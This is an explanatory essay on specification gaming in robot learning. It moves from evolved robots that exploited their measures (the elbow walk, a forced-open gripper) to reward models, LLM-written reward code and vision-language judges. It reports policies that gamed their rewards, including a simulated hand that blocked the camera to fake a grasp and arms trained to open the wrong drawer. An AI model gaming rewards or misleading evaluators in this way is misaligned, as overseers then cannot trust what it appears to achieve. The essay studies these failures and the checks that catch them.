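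A later version of the system is designed to keep policies out of unfamiliar states. It runs five predictors and subtracts their disagreement from the reward. Singh found that disagreement was a good guide to which predictions were worst but was much smaller than the actual errors. One standard deviation should cover about 68 per cent of outcomes, but it covered only 4.6 per cent. A designer can multiply the penalty to compensate, but choosing the multiplier requires some knowledge of the true errors, which are hardest to measure in states that nobody has recorded.

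## Robots that succeeded by means their designers had not allowed for

A search that scores every candidate on a real machine can't exploit a simulator's errors, but it can still reach a high score in a way nobody planned. Designers have to discard some of these results and are glad to keep others. Four robots show how hard it can be to tell the two kinds apart: a flapping machine that stood on its wing tips, a six-legged robot that walked on its elbows, an arm that forced open its own disabled gripper, and an arm that turned without the motor meant for turning it.

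### A flapping robot that pushed against the ground

In *Creation of a Learning, Flying Robot by Means of Evolution* (2002), Augustsson, Wolff and Nordin used genetic programming to make a winged robot produce lift. They worked at Chalmers, where Feldt had evolved his brake controllers a few years earlier. *Evolving Physically Simulated Flying Creatures for Efficient Cruising* (Shim and Kim, 2006) describes the experiment as online learning by a real robot with flat wings, which means the search scored its candidates on the robot itself.

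A news story copied to a pilots' forum (I. M. Esperto, 2002, *I believe I can fly*) describes the set-up in more detail. The robot could slide up and down two vertical poles, and a computer sent it 20 random instructions a second. It learned the principles of flying in three hours, though it never flew. Press reports from the time add that before it flapped, the robot raised itself by standing on its wing tips and by climbing on objects left nearby, reportedly books.

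The wing tips and the books come from journalists, but the mechanism is easy to believe. Lift is the upward push of the air, *L*. A sensor on the robot's body or on its support responds to the total upward push,

$$F_{up} = L + N$$

where *N* is the push from anything solid that the wings touch. Nothing in the total distinguishes air from a book. The table shows what three possible measures would record for a robot of weight *W* that is too weak to fly.

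| Measure | Stands on wing tips | Flaps, with lift of half its weight |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest height reached | about the length of a wing | little or nothing |
| Upward push, averaged over whole wingbeats | *W* | *W*/2 |
| The same, with nothing solid within reach | impossible | *W*/2 |

If the score had been height alone, flapping would have scored almost nothing, since lift equal to half the robot's weight can't raise it off its support. The search ended with flapping, so the rig presumably registered lift too small to raise the robot unaided, perhaps with a scale or a counterweight. But on a measure like that, standing on the wing tips scores *W*, more than any flapping this robot could manage, so selection should have favored standing. The search may have moved on to flapping because somebody cleared the books away and hung the robot higher, or because the score counted upward movement,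 which a robot that is already standing no longer produces.

Either way, the cheat did not rely on errors in simulated physics. Testing on the real machine removes the gap between simulation and reality, but the measurement used to calculate the score is just as fallible as before.

### What else can go wrong on real hardware

Three years later, NASA researchers ran a similar search that left the robot less to push against. Hunt, Hornby and Lohn, in *Toward Evolved Flight* (2005), ruled out simulation because one time step of flapping flight could take several hours to compute. They hung a radio-controlled mechanical bird with a 1.17-metre wingspan from a six-metre counterbalanced arm and let it fly in circles inside an unused wind tunnel. The search set the flapping rate and tail position. Each candidate flew for 15 seconds, and the researchers excluded the first third of the data.

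The fitness function in the early runs measured forward speed but not lift. The bird needs about 22 feet per second to stay up, but its best speed began at about 20 and fell to about 17 as gears and hinges wore loose. Lift grows roughly with the square of speed, so at the same attitude those speeds would support about 83 and 60 per cent of its weight. The drag of the arm accounts for some of the shortfall, but even the fastest bird on the arm had not shown that it could fly.

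Later runs divided speed by motor power, to reward efficiency. That ratio can favour going slowly. If the motor uses a fixed power *P*₀ plus an amount that grows with the cube of the speed *v*, then

$$\frac{v}{P_0 + kv^3} \quad \text{is greatest at} \quad v = \left(\frac{P_0}{2k}\right)^{1/3}$$

and nothing in the answer depends on staying in the air. With invented but reasonable figures of 5 watts fixed and another 40 watts at 20 feet per second, the best speed is about 8 feet per second, at which the wings would carry about an eighth of the bird's weight. Hunt and colleagues were under no illusion about this. They presented both objectives as steps on the way, and planned to require next that the speed and lift be enough for the bird to fly if it came off the arm.

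The precautions Hunt and colleagues took show the problems a hardware search faces instead of simulator bugs. In the first outdoor runs, gusts made some of the data unusable. A candidate could also owe its score to luck, so the algorithm replaced any that had reproduced more than four times. Each candidate also carried a fourth number, called a null variable, that passed through the whole control system but drove no motor. This is a good check because if the winners have similar values for the null variable, their similar values for the other three numbers may also be due to chance.

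A design can also work perfectly on the machine that scored it and nowhere else. Lehman and colleagues recount how Adrian Thompson evolved the wiring of a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations, the circuit made no mistakes, but it worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of that one chip. It performed worse when he switched off parts that weren't connected to the main circuit, so they had been affecting it electromagnetically. The score was accurate for that chip, but anyone who wanted a design that worked on many chips would have had to score it on several.

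### A six-legged robot that walked on its elbows

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Antoine Cully's team aimed to make a walking robot that could recover from damage, such as a broken leg, in under two minutes. Before any damage occurs, a search in simulation builds a library of different gaits. The damaged robot then tries a few of them on real ground and uses the results to find one that still works.

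An ordinary evolutionary algorithm is poor at building a library of different gaits, since it tends to fill its population with variants of one good gait. Cully's team instead used *MAP-Elites*, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best solution found for each of many kinds of behaviour. Researchers also use such methods to help searches that get stuck. In MAP-Elites, the designer chooses what makes two behaviours different. Cully's team distinguished gaits by the fraction of the time that each of the robot's six feet touched the ground, and used speed as the measure of fitness.

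1. Divide each dimension into steps. With five steps per foot, for instance, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 categories.
2. Simulate a controller, and record its speed and its six fractions.
3. If its category is empty, store it. If another controller is there already, keep the faster of the two.
4. Copy a stored controller, mutate the copy, and go back to step 2.

With *f*(*x*) for the speed of controller *x* and β(*x*) for its category, the algorithm is looking for a separate winner in every category *b*:

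$$x^*_b = \arg\max_{x:\ \beta(x) = b} f(x)$$

Here are four controllers arriving one after another, with invented speeds.

| Gait | Foot contact | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady walk | 50% for all six feet | 0.25 m/s | stored |
| Slower steady walk | 50% for all six feet | 0.20 m/s | discarded |
| Limp | 0% for one foot, 50% for the rest | 0.12 m/s | stored |
| Crawl on its back | 0% for all six feet | 0.04 m/s | stored |

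A search that ranked all four controllers by speed would discard the crawl immediately. MAP-Elites keeps it because it only has to be faster than other controllers that keep every foot off the ground.

Cully's team assumed the search would find no way for the robot to walk without its feet touching the ground, but it found one. The video showed that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows.

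The flip must have involved the feet, but it wasn't counted because the team did not score the first few tenths of a second of each simulation. They wanted to measure a gait's settled rhythm, whatever the robot's starting position. Sims had also left a settling period unscored, which closed a loophole in his simulations, but here it created one.

Lehman and colleagues list the elbow walk among legitimate solutions that went beyond what the experimenters expected, and it does fit the zero-contact category exactly. But the experimenters were using foot contact as a proxy for leg use. They wanted gaits that used the legs in different proportions, and they took zero contact to mean walking without using any legs. The elbow walker uses its legs the whole time. Its gait might help a robot whose feet had broken off, but a robot that had lost entire legs could not use it, and foot contact would be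 recorded as six zeros in both cases.

According to *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (2019), researchers nearly always pick the behaviour dimensions for this kind of search by hand, and the choice is crucial because it determines what counts as new. If Cully's team had recorded the load on each leg instead, the elbow walk would have fallen into another category, and the category for no leg use would probably have stayed empty, as the team had expected.

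A filled category is also only as reliable as the simulation behind it. *Recode*, an independent reprogramming of the same team's companion experiment with a robot arm, uses a two-dimensional simulation without forces. It does not filter out postures in which the arm collides with itself, so its library can include postures that a real arm could not take. Such errors matter less for the walking robot than they would elsewhere, because the robot tests the library's gaits on real ground and a bad entry would lead to one failed trial.

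### An arm that forced open its own gripper

Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites on a robot arm with a small box on a table. According to Lehman and colleagues, Ecarlat's team wanted a wide variety of controllers that together would move the box to as many places as possible. With a working gripper, the arm learned to grasp the box and even to throw it into a basket.

In a follow-up experiment they disabled the gripper so that it could no longer open or close. The arm should then have been able only to push the box about clumsily. Instead it did this:

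1. It pushed the box towards its own base with the closed gripper.
2. It drew the gripper in closer to the base as well.
3. It swept the gripper quickly across the table into the box, which forced the fingers apart and left the box wedged between them.
4. It carried the box wherever it liked.

The fingers no longer responded to commands, but force could still open them, and whatever resisted the opening then supplied the grip. The resistance had to be weak enough for the fingers to open but strong enough for them to hold the box. A wide range of resistance would work, because a light box needs little grip. Two fingers hold a box of mass *m* by friction if each presses with at least *mg*/2μ, where μ is the coefficient of friction. For a 50-gram box and μ = 0.5, that is about half a newton, which equals the weight of the box. A motor could provide that force just by resisting being turned.

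MAP-Elites is well suited to finding such a trick because it stores the first controller to reach each category of outcome, however it does so. Pushing cannot raise a box high above the table, so the first controller to get it there fills an empty category. Mutated copies that grip the box the same way but move it elsewhere then fill other empty categories, across the whole space the arm can reach.

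Lehman and colleagues write that this undermined the experimenters' intent. That is true if the aim was to study what an arm can do without grasping, since the follow-up no longer tested that. But someone whose robot arm had broken where nobody could repair it would have welcomed the result. They would still want to try it on the real gripper first, because hitting a box hard enough to force a motor backwards may strip its gears, and how far a simulated finger gives way depends on the simulation's settings.

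### An arm that turned without its main motor

Unlike Ecarlat's team, who disabled their gripper deliberately, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen accidentally disabled the main motor of an arm called OSCAR-6, which they evolved neural networks to control in 1996. According to the Neural Networks Research Group's *Robot Control* page, the wider project ran from 1994 to 1997 and evolved controllers for a simulated arm, which the page calls Simderella, that had to reach a target while avoiding obstacles.

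Lehman and colleagues report that after the two researchers modified the simulator, the search still found a way for the arm to reach a point in mid-air, but it took five times as long. When the researchers watched the arm, they found that the motor meant to turn it towards distant targets wasn't working. Instead, the arm slowly swung its elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, and inertia turned the whole robot slightly. It repeated this until it reached the target.

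The difference between the slow swing and the fast one is essential. If the base turned without any friction, swinging the elbow out and back would leave the arm facing the way it started, because every turn in one direction would be undone by an equal turn in the other. Friction breaks the symmetry: a gentle movement isn't enough to shift the base, and a sharp one is. Suppose, with invented figures, that the whole arm has a moment of inertia of 1 kg m² about its base, that the forearm contributes 0.1 of this, and that friction holds the base against anything up to 1 N m. The elbow can then accelerate the forearm at up to 10 rad/s² without moving the base. After 0.6 seconds the forearm is turning at 6 rad/s. If the elbow then stops dead, the forearm's momentum passes to the whole arm, which starts to turn at

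$$\omega = \frac{0.1 \times 6}{1} = 0.6 \text{ rad/s}$$

and friction brings it to rest after

$$\theta = \frac{1 \times 0.6^2}{2 \times 1} = 0.18 \text{ rad} \approx 10°$$

So nine whips would turn it through a right angle. At half the speed, each whip would turn it only a quarter as far.

All of this depends on how the simulator treats friction in an unpowered joint. The gears of a real motor might hold the base still no matter how hard the elbow whipped. If they don't, the controller is a good way to run an arm whose main motor has failed, but a poor way to run the healthy arm the researchers thought they had.

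Feldt became suspicious because his programs were too good too soon. The arm's final performance was not suspicious, because it reached its targets. The only symptom of the bug was the extra training time, which a researcher with no earlier runs to compare would not have noticed.

### Asking whether the designer would keep it

The table puts the four solutions side by side, with a purpose that each would serve and one that it would defeat.

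| Solution | Literal objective | Unstated assumption | Would serve | Would defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing on wing tips | Lift | Only the air can push the robot up | nothing to do with flight | flying |
| Walking on elbows | The fastest gait with no foot contact | A leg whose foot is off the ground is not in use | moving with broken feet | carrying a camera on its back |
| Forcing the gripper open | The box in as many places as possible | Fingers that can't move themselves can't be moved | working on after a breakdown | studying an arm that can't grasp |
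| Whipping the elbow | Reaching the target | The main motor works | reaching with a dead motor | controlling a healthy arm |

Three of the four solutions have an entry in both of the last two columns, because whether a solution is an exploit or an invention depends on what somebody wants the robot for, not on the movement itself or the surprise it caused. This suggests a simple test, in which a solution is an invention if the designer would accept it after seeing how it works and knowing where it will be used, and an exploit otherwise. The wing tips fail this test for anybody who wants the robot to fly, while the other three solutions pass or fail depending on what the owner wants the robot to do.

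Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. The textbook solution is to steer by comparing two light sensors, but many of their robots spun towards the light in loops, and some backed into it. Lehman and colleagues explain that spinning was much easier for the search to find because, unlike the textbook method, it doesn't need a delicate balance between the two wheels. Searches find loopholes for the same reason: they are easier to find. But the spinning robots also coped better with differences between individual robots, got stuck in corners less often, and still worked at high motor speeds where the textbook method failed. Spinning did the job on the real machines, so there is little reason to reject it as a solution.

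A designer who had been more specific about how a robot should move would never have seen them. Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, sort fitness functions by how much knowledge of the solution the designer builds in. At one end are functions that score only the outcome. For a robot that had to carry a peg out of an arena, the score was simply the time left on the clock when it finished. At the other end are functions that reward particular movements. One experiment in their survey, on driving about without hitting walls, used the speeds of the left and right wheels:

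$$f = (v_l + v_r) - |v_l - v_r|$$

Under this formula, a robot that drives straight with both wheels at speed 1 scores 2, while one that drives in loops with its wheels at 1 and 0.2 scores 0.4. Selection would therefore have eliminated the spinners from Watson and Ficici's population. The formula would still have been open to exploits, because a robot pressed against a wall with both wheels slipping at full speed also scores 2.

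Nelson and colleagues want fitness functions with as little built-in knowledge as possible, so that evolution can produce something new, and complain that many researchers in the field more or less tell the robot how to do the task. But a function that rewards any way of reaching the outcome also rewards bad ways. In another experiment they describe, robots earned points only for visiting three places in the right order, and the researchers still had to add one rule about movement, a 30-point penalty for robots that did nothing but spin on the spot. A slightly broader ban on spinning would have excluded some of the best robots in the light-seeking experiment.

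Asking whether the designer would accept a solution cannot help anyone write an objective, because the solution has to exist before the designer can judge it. Worse, a designer who has seen the result may adjust the standard to suit it. The elbow walk is charming, but a team that found it less charming might have called it a bug.

It doesn't matter much that the test comes after the results if it is only used to sort them. Hindsight bias usually does harm when people claim that someone should have foreseen a result, and the test makes no such claim. The shifting standard is a more serious problem, and the best answer is to settle the standard before the run. The designer writes down what the solution is for and the conditions it will have to work in, then tries it in those conditions after the run. This replaces the question of whether the solution is cheating with whether it works where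 it will be used, which can be checked.

Babak Hodjat's experience shows how this can go. He evolved a set of rules for passing on one chosen input signal out of several, and got a solution with apparently too few rules to do the job. Lehman and colleagues report that the experimenters took it for an exploit and tested it on every possible input, expecting to expose a fault in the scoring. It passed every case. The rules made use of the order in which the program evaluated them, and so got some of their work done for free. Had the verdict rested on how the solution looked, they would have thrown out a correct one. (On a system that evaluated rules in a different order it might well fail, so the conditions still need writing down.)

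Engineers can seldom test a robot in every possible case, and a purpose written in advance can omit the same things as the fitness function. No one on Cully's team would have thought to write that the robot should stay the right way up. But a purpose stated in ordinary words can cover much more than a formula, because a person will interpret it. "It has to carry a camera" would be enough to reject the elbow walk, even if the person who wrote it had never imagined a robot on its back.

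Someone has to watch the gaits, and watching 15,625 of them for one minute each would take 260 hours. Cully's team watched the elbow walker because they had been sure its category would be empty.

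## Robot rewards from human judgement and from language models

A person can't watch everything a search produces, but can compare several hundred pairs of short clips in an hour. A neural network called a *reward model* can learn from those comparisons to score the rest. This could fill the gaps that formulas leave, since people can reject behaviour that they never thought to forbid. A language model can also supply the reward in place of a person, either by writing the reward function as code or by scoring camera images of the robot.

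All three methods have taught robots useful skills, but each has also produced policies that scored well without doing what the designer wanted.

### Fitting a reward to choices between clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), trained simulated robots without showing the learning algorithm the real reward for the task. Three processes ran at the same time:

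1. The policy acted in the simulator, and the algorithm adjusted it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. A person watched two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one.
3. The reward model adjusted its predictions to fit all the choices so far.

The reward model assigns a number *r̂* to each observation *o* and action *a*. Write *R*₁ and *R*₂ for the totals over the two clips. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

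$$\hat{P}(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}, \qquad R_i = \sum_t \hat{r}(o^i_t, a^i_t)$$

The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals. If clip 1 totals 3 and clip 2 totals 2, the model predicts a 73 per cent chance that the person will choose clip 1. If the totals are equal, it predicts 50 per cent. Fitting the model means minimising −log *P̂* for the clips that people chose, which raises the totals of chosen clips and lowers those of rejected ones. People sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the answer is, so the model also assumes that one choice in ten is random, which lowers the 73 per cent to 71.

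On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons gave results close to those of training on the real reward. Contractors made most of the comparisons, taking three to five seconds for each. On the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, their choices worked better than choices computed from the real reward. Christiano and colleagues think this was because they had asked people to prefer a robot that was "standing upright".

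The method is most useful when a behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to define. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an article about the same research, describes a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person under an hour to make. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip, but it produced a less elegant flip.

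A reward model is reliable only for behaviour like that in the clips people have judged. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, policies sometimes learned bizarre behaviour. In the video game Pong, one policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the policy changes.

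### A hand between the object and the camera

Continued feedback does not help if the person giving it can't see what is wrong. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which made it look as though it had grasped the object.

The trick works because a single camera records the direction of each point but not its distance. A point *x* to the side of the camera's axis and *z* in front of the lens appears in the image at a position proportional to *x*/*z*, so all points along one line of sight appear at the same spot. Suppose the object is 2 metres from the camera and the hand stops 20 cm short of it. The hand then looks only about 11 per cent larger than it would at the object, a difference that someone judging a two-second clip could easily miss.

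If people can't tell a real grasp from a fake one, they will choose each about half the time. The formula gives 50 per cent only when the two totals are equal, so the reward model learns to pay the same for both. The policy will then favour whichever it can do more reliably. If a real grasp succeeds in 60 per cent of attempts and the fake one looks right in 95 per cent, faking earns more. (OpenAI doesn't say how often the hand did this, so these figures are invented.)

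The gap here is in the measurement, which depends on what a person can see from a particular camera angle, rather than in a faulty formula. The reward model may have fitted people's choices perfectly.

OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, and reports that this fixed the problem. Later writers on human feedback often cite the hand as an example of how training on an evaluator's choices can reward anything that looks better than it is. A second camera would probably have exposed this particular trick. Some recent robot studies instead compare the judge's scores with the simulator's record of every object's position, which the judge never sees.

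### Reward code from a language model

Another way to use outside judgement is to have a language model write the formula. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, cite a survey in which 92 per cent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89 per cent said that their rewards were suboptimal. The Eureka system gives the trial and error to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI:

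1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define what the robot can sense and do. It then writes 16 reward functions.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each reward function in simulation.
3. A fitness function *F*, supplied by a person, scores the policies.
4. A program summarises in text how *F* and each term of the best reward function changed during training.
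5. GPT-4 reads the best reward function and the summary, and writes 16 revised versions.

Eureka is an evolutionary algorithm whose candidates are reward functions, with GPT-4 making the mutations. It samples five batches per search and runs the whole search five times, for about 400 reward functions per task. Its summaries include details of each reward term because a single score doesn't show which term failed. Leaving out these details reduced the average normalised score across nine of the tasks by 28.6 per cent.

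Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, including a quadcopter and several dexterous hands. They report that its rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83 per cent of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. The 83 per cent seems to include ties, since in their detailed results Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other, or 24 of the 29 tasks.

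The comparison favored the human rewards in one respect, because the benchmarks used a learning algorithm tuned to suit them. But the final measure was *F*, which Eureka had already used to choose among its candidates. If *F* had a gap, a reward function that taught the robot to exploit it would have counted as an improvement. The results show that GPT-4 is good at writing rewards that raise a given score, but a person still had to supply that score.

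One experiment replaced *F* with a person's written comments. The task was to make a simulated humanoid run as fast as possible, and GPT-4's first reward function rewarded forward speed and penalized using energy, straining joints and falling.

| Round | What GPT-4 added or removed | What the person saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed, with basic penalties | A forward squat jump |
| 2 | Terms for alternating legs and an upright torso, and a penalty for jumping | A duck walk, with the torso very low |
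| 3 | A reward for height and a penalty for a low torso | Hopping on one foot |
| 4 | A penalty for unequal use of the legs, but no penalty for a low torso | The missing penalty, which the person asked GPT-4 to restore |

The code explains some of this. The reward term for an upright torso measured its tilt but not its height, so a crouching robot could receive the full reward. The term for alternating legs measured the difference between two sensor readings at a single moment, so a robot could receive that reward by keeping the difference constant instead of alternating its legs. This may have encouraged the hopping.

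Ma and colleagues then showed 20 people videos of the final policy and of one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the policy that had received human comments, although it ran a little more slowly.

### Safety instructions and a real quadruped

All of Eureka's results come from simulation. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) adapted the system for real robots in *DrEureka*. They point out that a policy can often raise its simulated score by overexerting the motors or moving unnaturally, so a search that uses only that score tends to favour reward functions without safety terms.

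The first change was to add safety instructions to the prompt. For the Go1, a small four-legged robot, the original instruction was to run forward at 2 metres per second. The new one added that the torso should stay level and about 0.34 m above the ground, and that the legs should move smoothly and stay away from their joint limits.

The second change was *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulator's friction, masses and other physical settings during training so that the policy can't depend on one set of values. DrEureka first tests how far each setting can change before an initial policy fails. GPT-4 then chooses narrower ranges within those limits.

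The table gives results for the real robot on a 5-metre indoor track.

| Reward | Randomisation | Speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | Chosen by people | 1.32 m/s | 4.17 m |
| Eureka, without safety instructions | None | 0 m/s | 0 m |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 m/s | 4.17 m |
| DrEureka | Chosen by people | 1.35 m/s | 4.83 m |
| DrEureka | Chosen by GPT-4, average of 16 versions | 1.66 m/s | 4.64 m |
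| DrEureka | Chosen by GPT-4, best version | 1.83 m/s | 5.00 m |

The second and third rows give the best evidence that the safety instructions helped. Neither policy was trained with randomisation, and only the one with the safer reward could walk. When people chose the randomisation ranges, policies trained on DrEureka's reward were about as fast as those trained on the human one, so most of DrEureka's speed advantage came from GPT-4's choice of ranges. That choice depended on the initial tests. When GPT-4 picked ranges without them, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately triggered the robot's motor protection.

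It is fairer to compare the human design with the average than with the best version, because Ma and colleagues found the best version by trying all 16 on the real robot. They had also trained the human-designed policy to run at a range of speeds, not only at 2 metres per second.

The reward function that GPT-4 wrote for the Go1 multiplies its terms together:

$$r = e^{-|v-2|} \cdot e^{-5|h-0.34|} \cdot e^{-5d} \cdot L \cdot e^{-0.1a}$$

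Here *v* is forward speed, *h* is the height of the torso, *d* is the torso's deviation from level, and *a* is the change in the motor commands since the last step. *L* is 0 if any joint is past its limit and 1 otherwise. If the terms were added, a robot could make up for bad posture by going faster. Because they are multiplied, a robot that runs at exactly 2 metres per second with its torso 20 cm too low loses 63 per cent of the reward, and one that forces a joint past its limit gets nothing.

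Ma and colleagues also had to anticipate a simulator exploit in a second task, in which a robot hand had to turn a cube on its palm. The simulator sometimes registered extreme turning speeds, so they capped the speed counted towards the fitness score at 0.25 radians per second and gave GPT-4 the same target. The final reward function still gave more reward for faster turning, up to 1.25 radians per second. On the real hand, the best DrEureka policy turned the cube 9.39 radians in 20 seconds, compared with 3.24 for the human-designed policy. The average DrEureka policy turned it 4.67 radians but dropped it after about 16 seconds, while the human-designed policy held it for the full 20.

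More recent work on legged robots uses language models for narrower tasks. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, a 2026 case study of a quadruped, a software agent found, transferred and tuned reward terms from published code instead of writing new ones. *MimicAgent* (2026) found that generated reward functions were brittle and often didn't follow the instructions accurately, especially for unusual bodies such as quadrupeds with wheels. It instead has the language model generate a rough path for the robot's body and feet, then trains a policy from that path.

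The argument for this approach is that people find it much easier to describe a movement than to design a reward for it, and the same should be true of a language model trained on what people write. Policies trained this way also worked on real robots. But a robot that has to follow a given path is less likely to discover a better one, as the spinning robots did when they found their way to a light.

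### Asking a model whether the robot succeeded

A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input, so it can judge a video of a robot against a written instruction. Developers then don't have to write a reward formula or pay people to compare clips. *Large Reward Models* (2026) describes a real robot that was supposed to put a toy giraffe in a bowl. The original policy put the giraffe beside the bowl, and further training with scores from a vision-language model corrected this.

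Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) show in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* that the same approach can fail badly. They used the vision-language model Qwen3-VL to detect whether a simulated arm had completed its task. When the task was to fit a nut onto a peg, the predicted reward rose during training, but the arm never succeeded. The model tended to classify the task as complete too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the nut.

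To measure such errors, Gumbsch and colleagues took three successful demonstrations of a task and cut each one off at every possible point. Most of the clips end before the task is complete, so a good judge should reject them. On a task of moving a can, Qwen3-VL wrongly accepted 26.1 per cent of the incomplete clips.

That is a serious problem for a policy that rarely succeeds. If it succeeds in 5 per cent of its attempts, and the judge accepts every success and 26.1 per cent of failures, then

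$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.261} \approx 17\%$$

of the rewards are for real successes. The other 83 per cent reinforce failures. (This assumes that the judge makes errors on whole attempts at the same rate as on the clips.)

Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction and leaves the judge's network unchanged. A second vision-language model looks at the mistakes and proposes a new wording, and the system keeps it if it scores better on the clips. The score is

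$$\text{share of incomplete clips rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of complete clips accepted}$$

On the can task, the best wording reduced false acceptances to zero, but the judge now accepted only 68.8 per cent of complete clips. That is a good trade for training, because rejecting a real success only slows learning, whereas accepting a failed attempt rewards the wrong behaviour.

This score also has a loophole, because a judge that rejects everything scores 1.00 and a perfect judge scores only 1.01. The wording that Gumbsch and colleagues chose scores about 1.007. They found that the search rarely recovered once it reached a wording that rejected everything, so they ran the search several times from different starting points and kept the best result.

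The new instructions improved training on the simulated tasks, raising the success rate by up to 40 per cent. On a real Franka arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the policy trained with the new instruction did about as well as one trained with a hand-written test for success. After around 100 attempts, its success rate was 20 per cent higher than that of a policy trained with the original instruction. The experiment on the real arm covered one task and three training runs.

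According to *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), a vision-language model can give contradictory rewards to the same robot motion when the task description is paraphrased. Some of the best instructions that Demo2Reward found were even false. One described a blue stick as red, apparently because the stick looked red to the model when the gripper was next to it.

Another approach omits the reward model. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) uses a vision-language model to choose between pieces of robot behaviour and trains the policy directly on those choices. This prevents errors in a learned reward from building up during training, but the policy still learns from any wrong choices the vision-language model makes.

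### A robot that learned to open the wrong drawer

Anyone watching the arm that never succeeded could have seen it failing. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a failure that is harder to notice because real performance improves at the same time.

A simulated robot arm was trained to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Robometer, a vision-language reward model built for robots, estimated the probability of success from eight frames of each attempt. The simulator separately recorded which drawers had moved. An attempt counted as a *wrong-object failure* if the arm failed to open the middle drawer but pulled the upper one, which was already partly open, more than 20 mm further.

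Before training, the arm succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. The table shows the percentage-point changes after training with different rewards.

| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own record of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training with rewards from RoboReward-8B added about twice as many wrong-drawer failures as successes. Training with rewards from the simulator's record increased successes and hardly changed the number of wrong-drawer failures, so the fault was in the learned rewards, not in the robot or the training method.

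The same thing happened on a real Franka arm, using the policies trained in simulation. Each row of the next table covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

After training with Robometer, the real arm opened the wrong drawer in 29 trials and the right one in 21. The two trained policies differ by 14.2 points in wrong-drawer failures (95 per cent interval about 4 to 25), so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

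A researcher would normally check whether the reward model can tell successes from failures. Robometer seems to pass. If one success and one failure are picked at random from the untrained policy's attempts, it gives the success the higher score 85 per cent of the time. But most failures are attempts in which the arm achieves very little, and these are easy to recognise. When the failure is an opened wrong drawer, the figure falls to 54 per cent, little better than a coin toss. Wrong-drawer attempts make up only 17 per cent of all failures, so they barely affect the overall figure:

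$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85$$

When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Both drawers are in view, so the camera does not explain this error. The scores reflected whether a drawer was opened, but not whether it was the one named in the instruction.

### Predicting the failure before training

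Luo and colleagues explain why both outcomes increased. Their training method rewards high scores but discourages the policy from moving too far from its starting behaviour. In the ideal case, such training multiplies the original probability of each attempt by

$$e^{r/\beta}$$

and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here *r* is the attempt's reward, and a smaller *β* means stronger training. When training is weak, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. It doesn't have to score higher than success.

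The table applies this to the drawer as if each attempt received the average score for its outcome. The score for other failures is calculated from the remaining figures, and *β* is set to 0.5 to give about the right amount of change.

| Outcome | Before | Average score | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% | 25% |
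| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% | 48% |

Robometer gave success a slightly higher score than opening the wrong drawer. But both scored far above the overall average of 0.32, so both became more common, while other failures became less common.

Luo and colleagues tested the explanation on a second task by predicting the results in advance. The simulated arm had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with a decoy cube nearby. Before training, the policy chose between the cubes by position. Robometer gave higher scores when the arm took a cube from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. The team predicted that training would make the arm stack the wrong cube more often if a similar-looking decoy was in that position, but not in two other arrangements. The rate of wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in the first arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

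In one of the successful arrangements, the two cubes had swapped places. Robometer's bias towards one position favoured the correct cube in that arrangement, so a researcher who tested only that one would have concluded that the reward worked well.

Luo and colleagues tested a check that researchers can run before training. A researcher runs the untrained policy, labels each outcome, and compares the average reward for the wrong outcome with the average reward for the attempts that outcome could replace. The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, while one training run takes 5,040. Its predictions were right in all nine studies, although Luo and colleagues made two of them after training. All nine studies used one of two simulated tasks, and nobody seems to have repeated the work independently yet.

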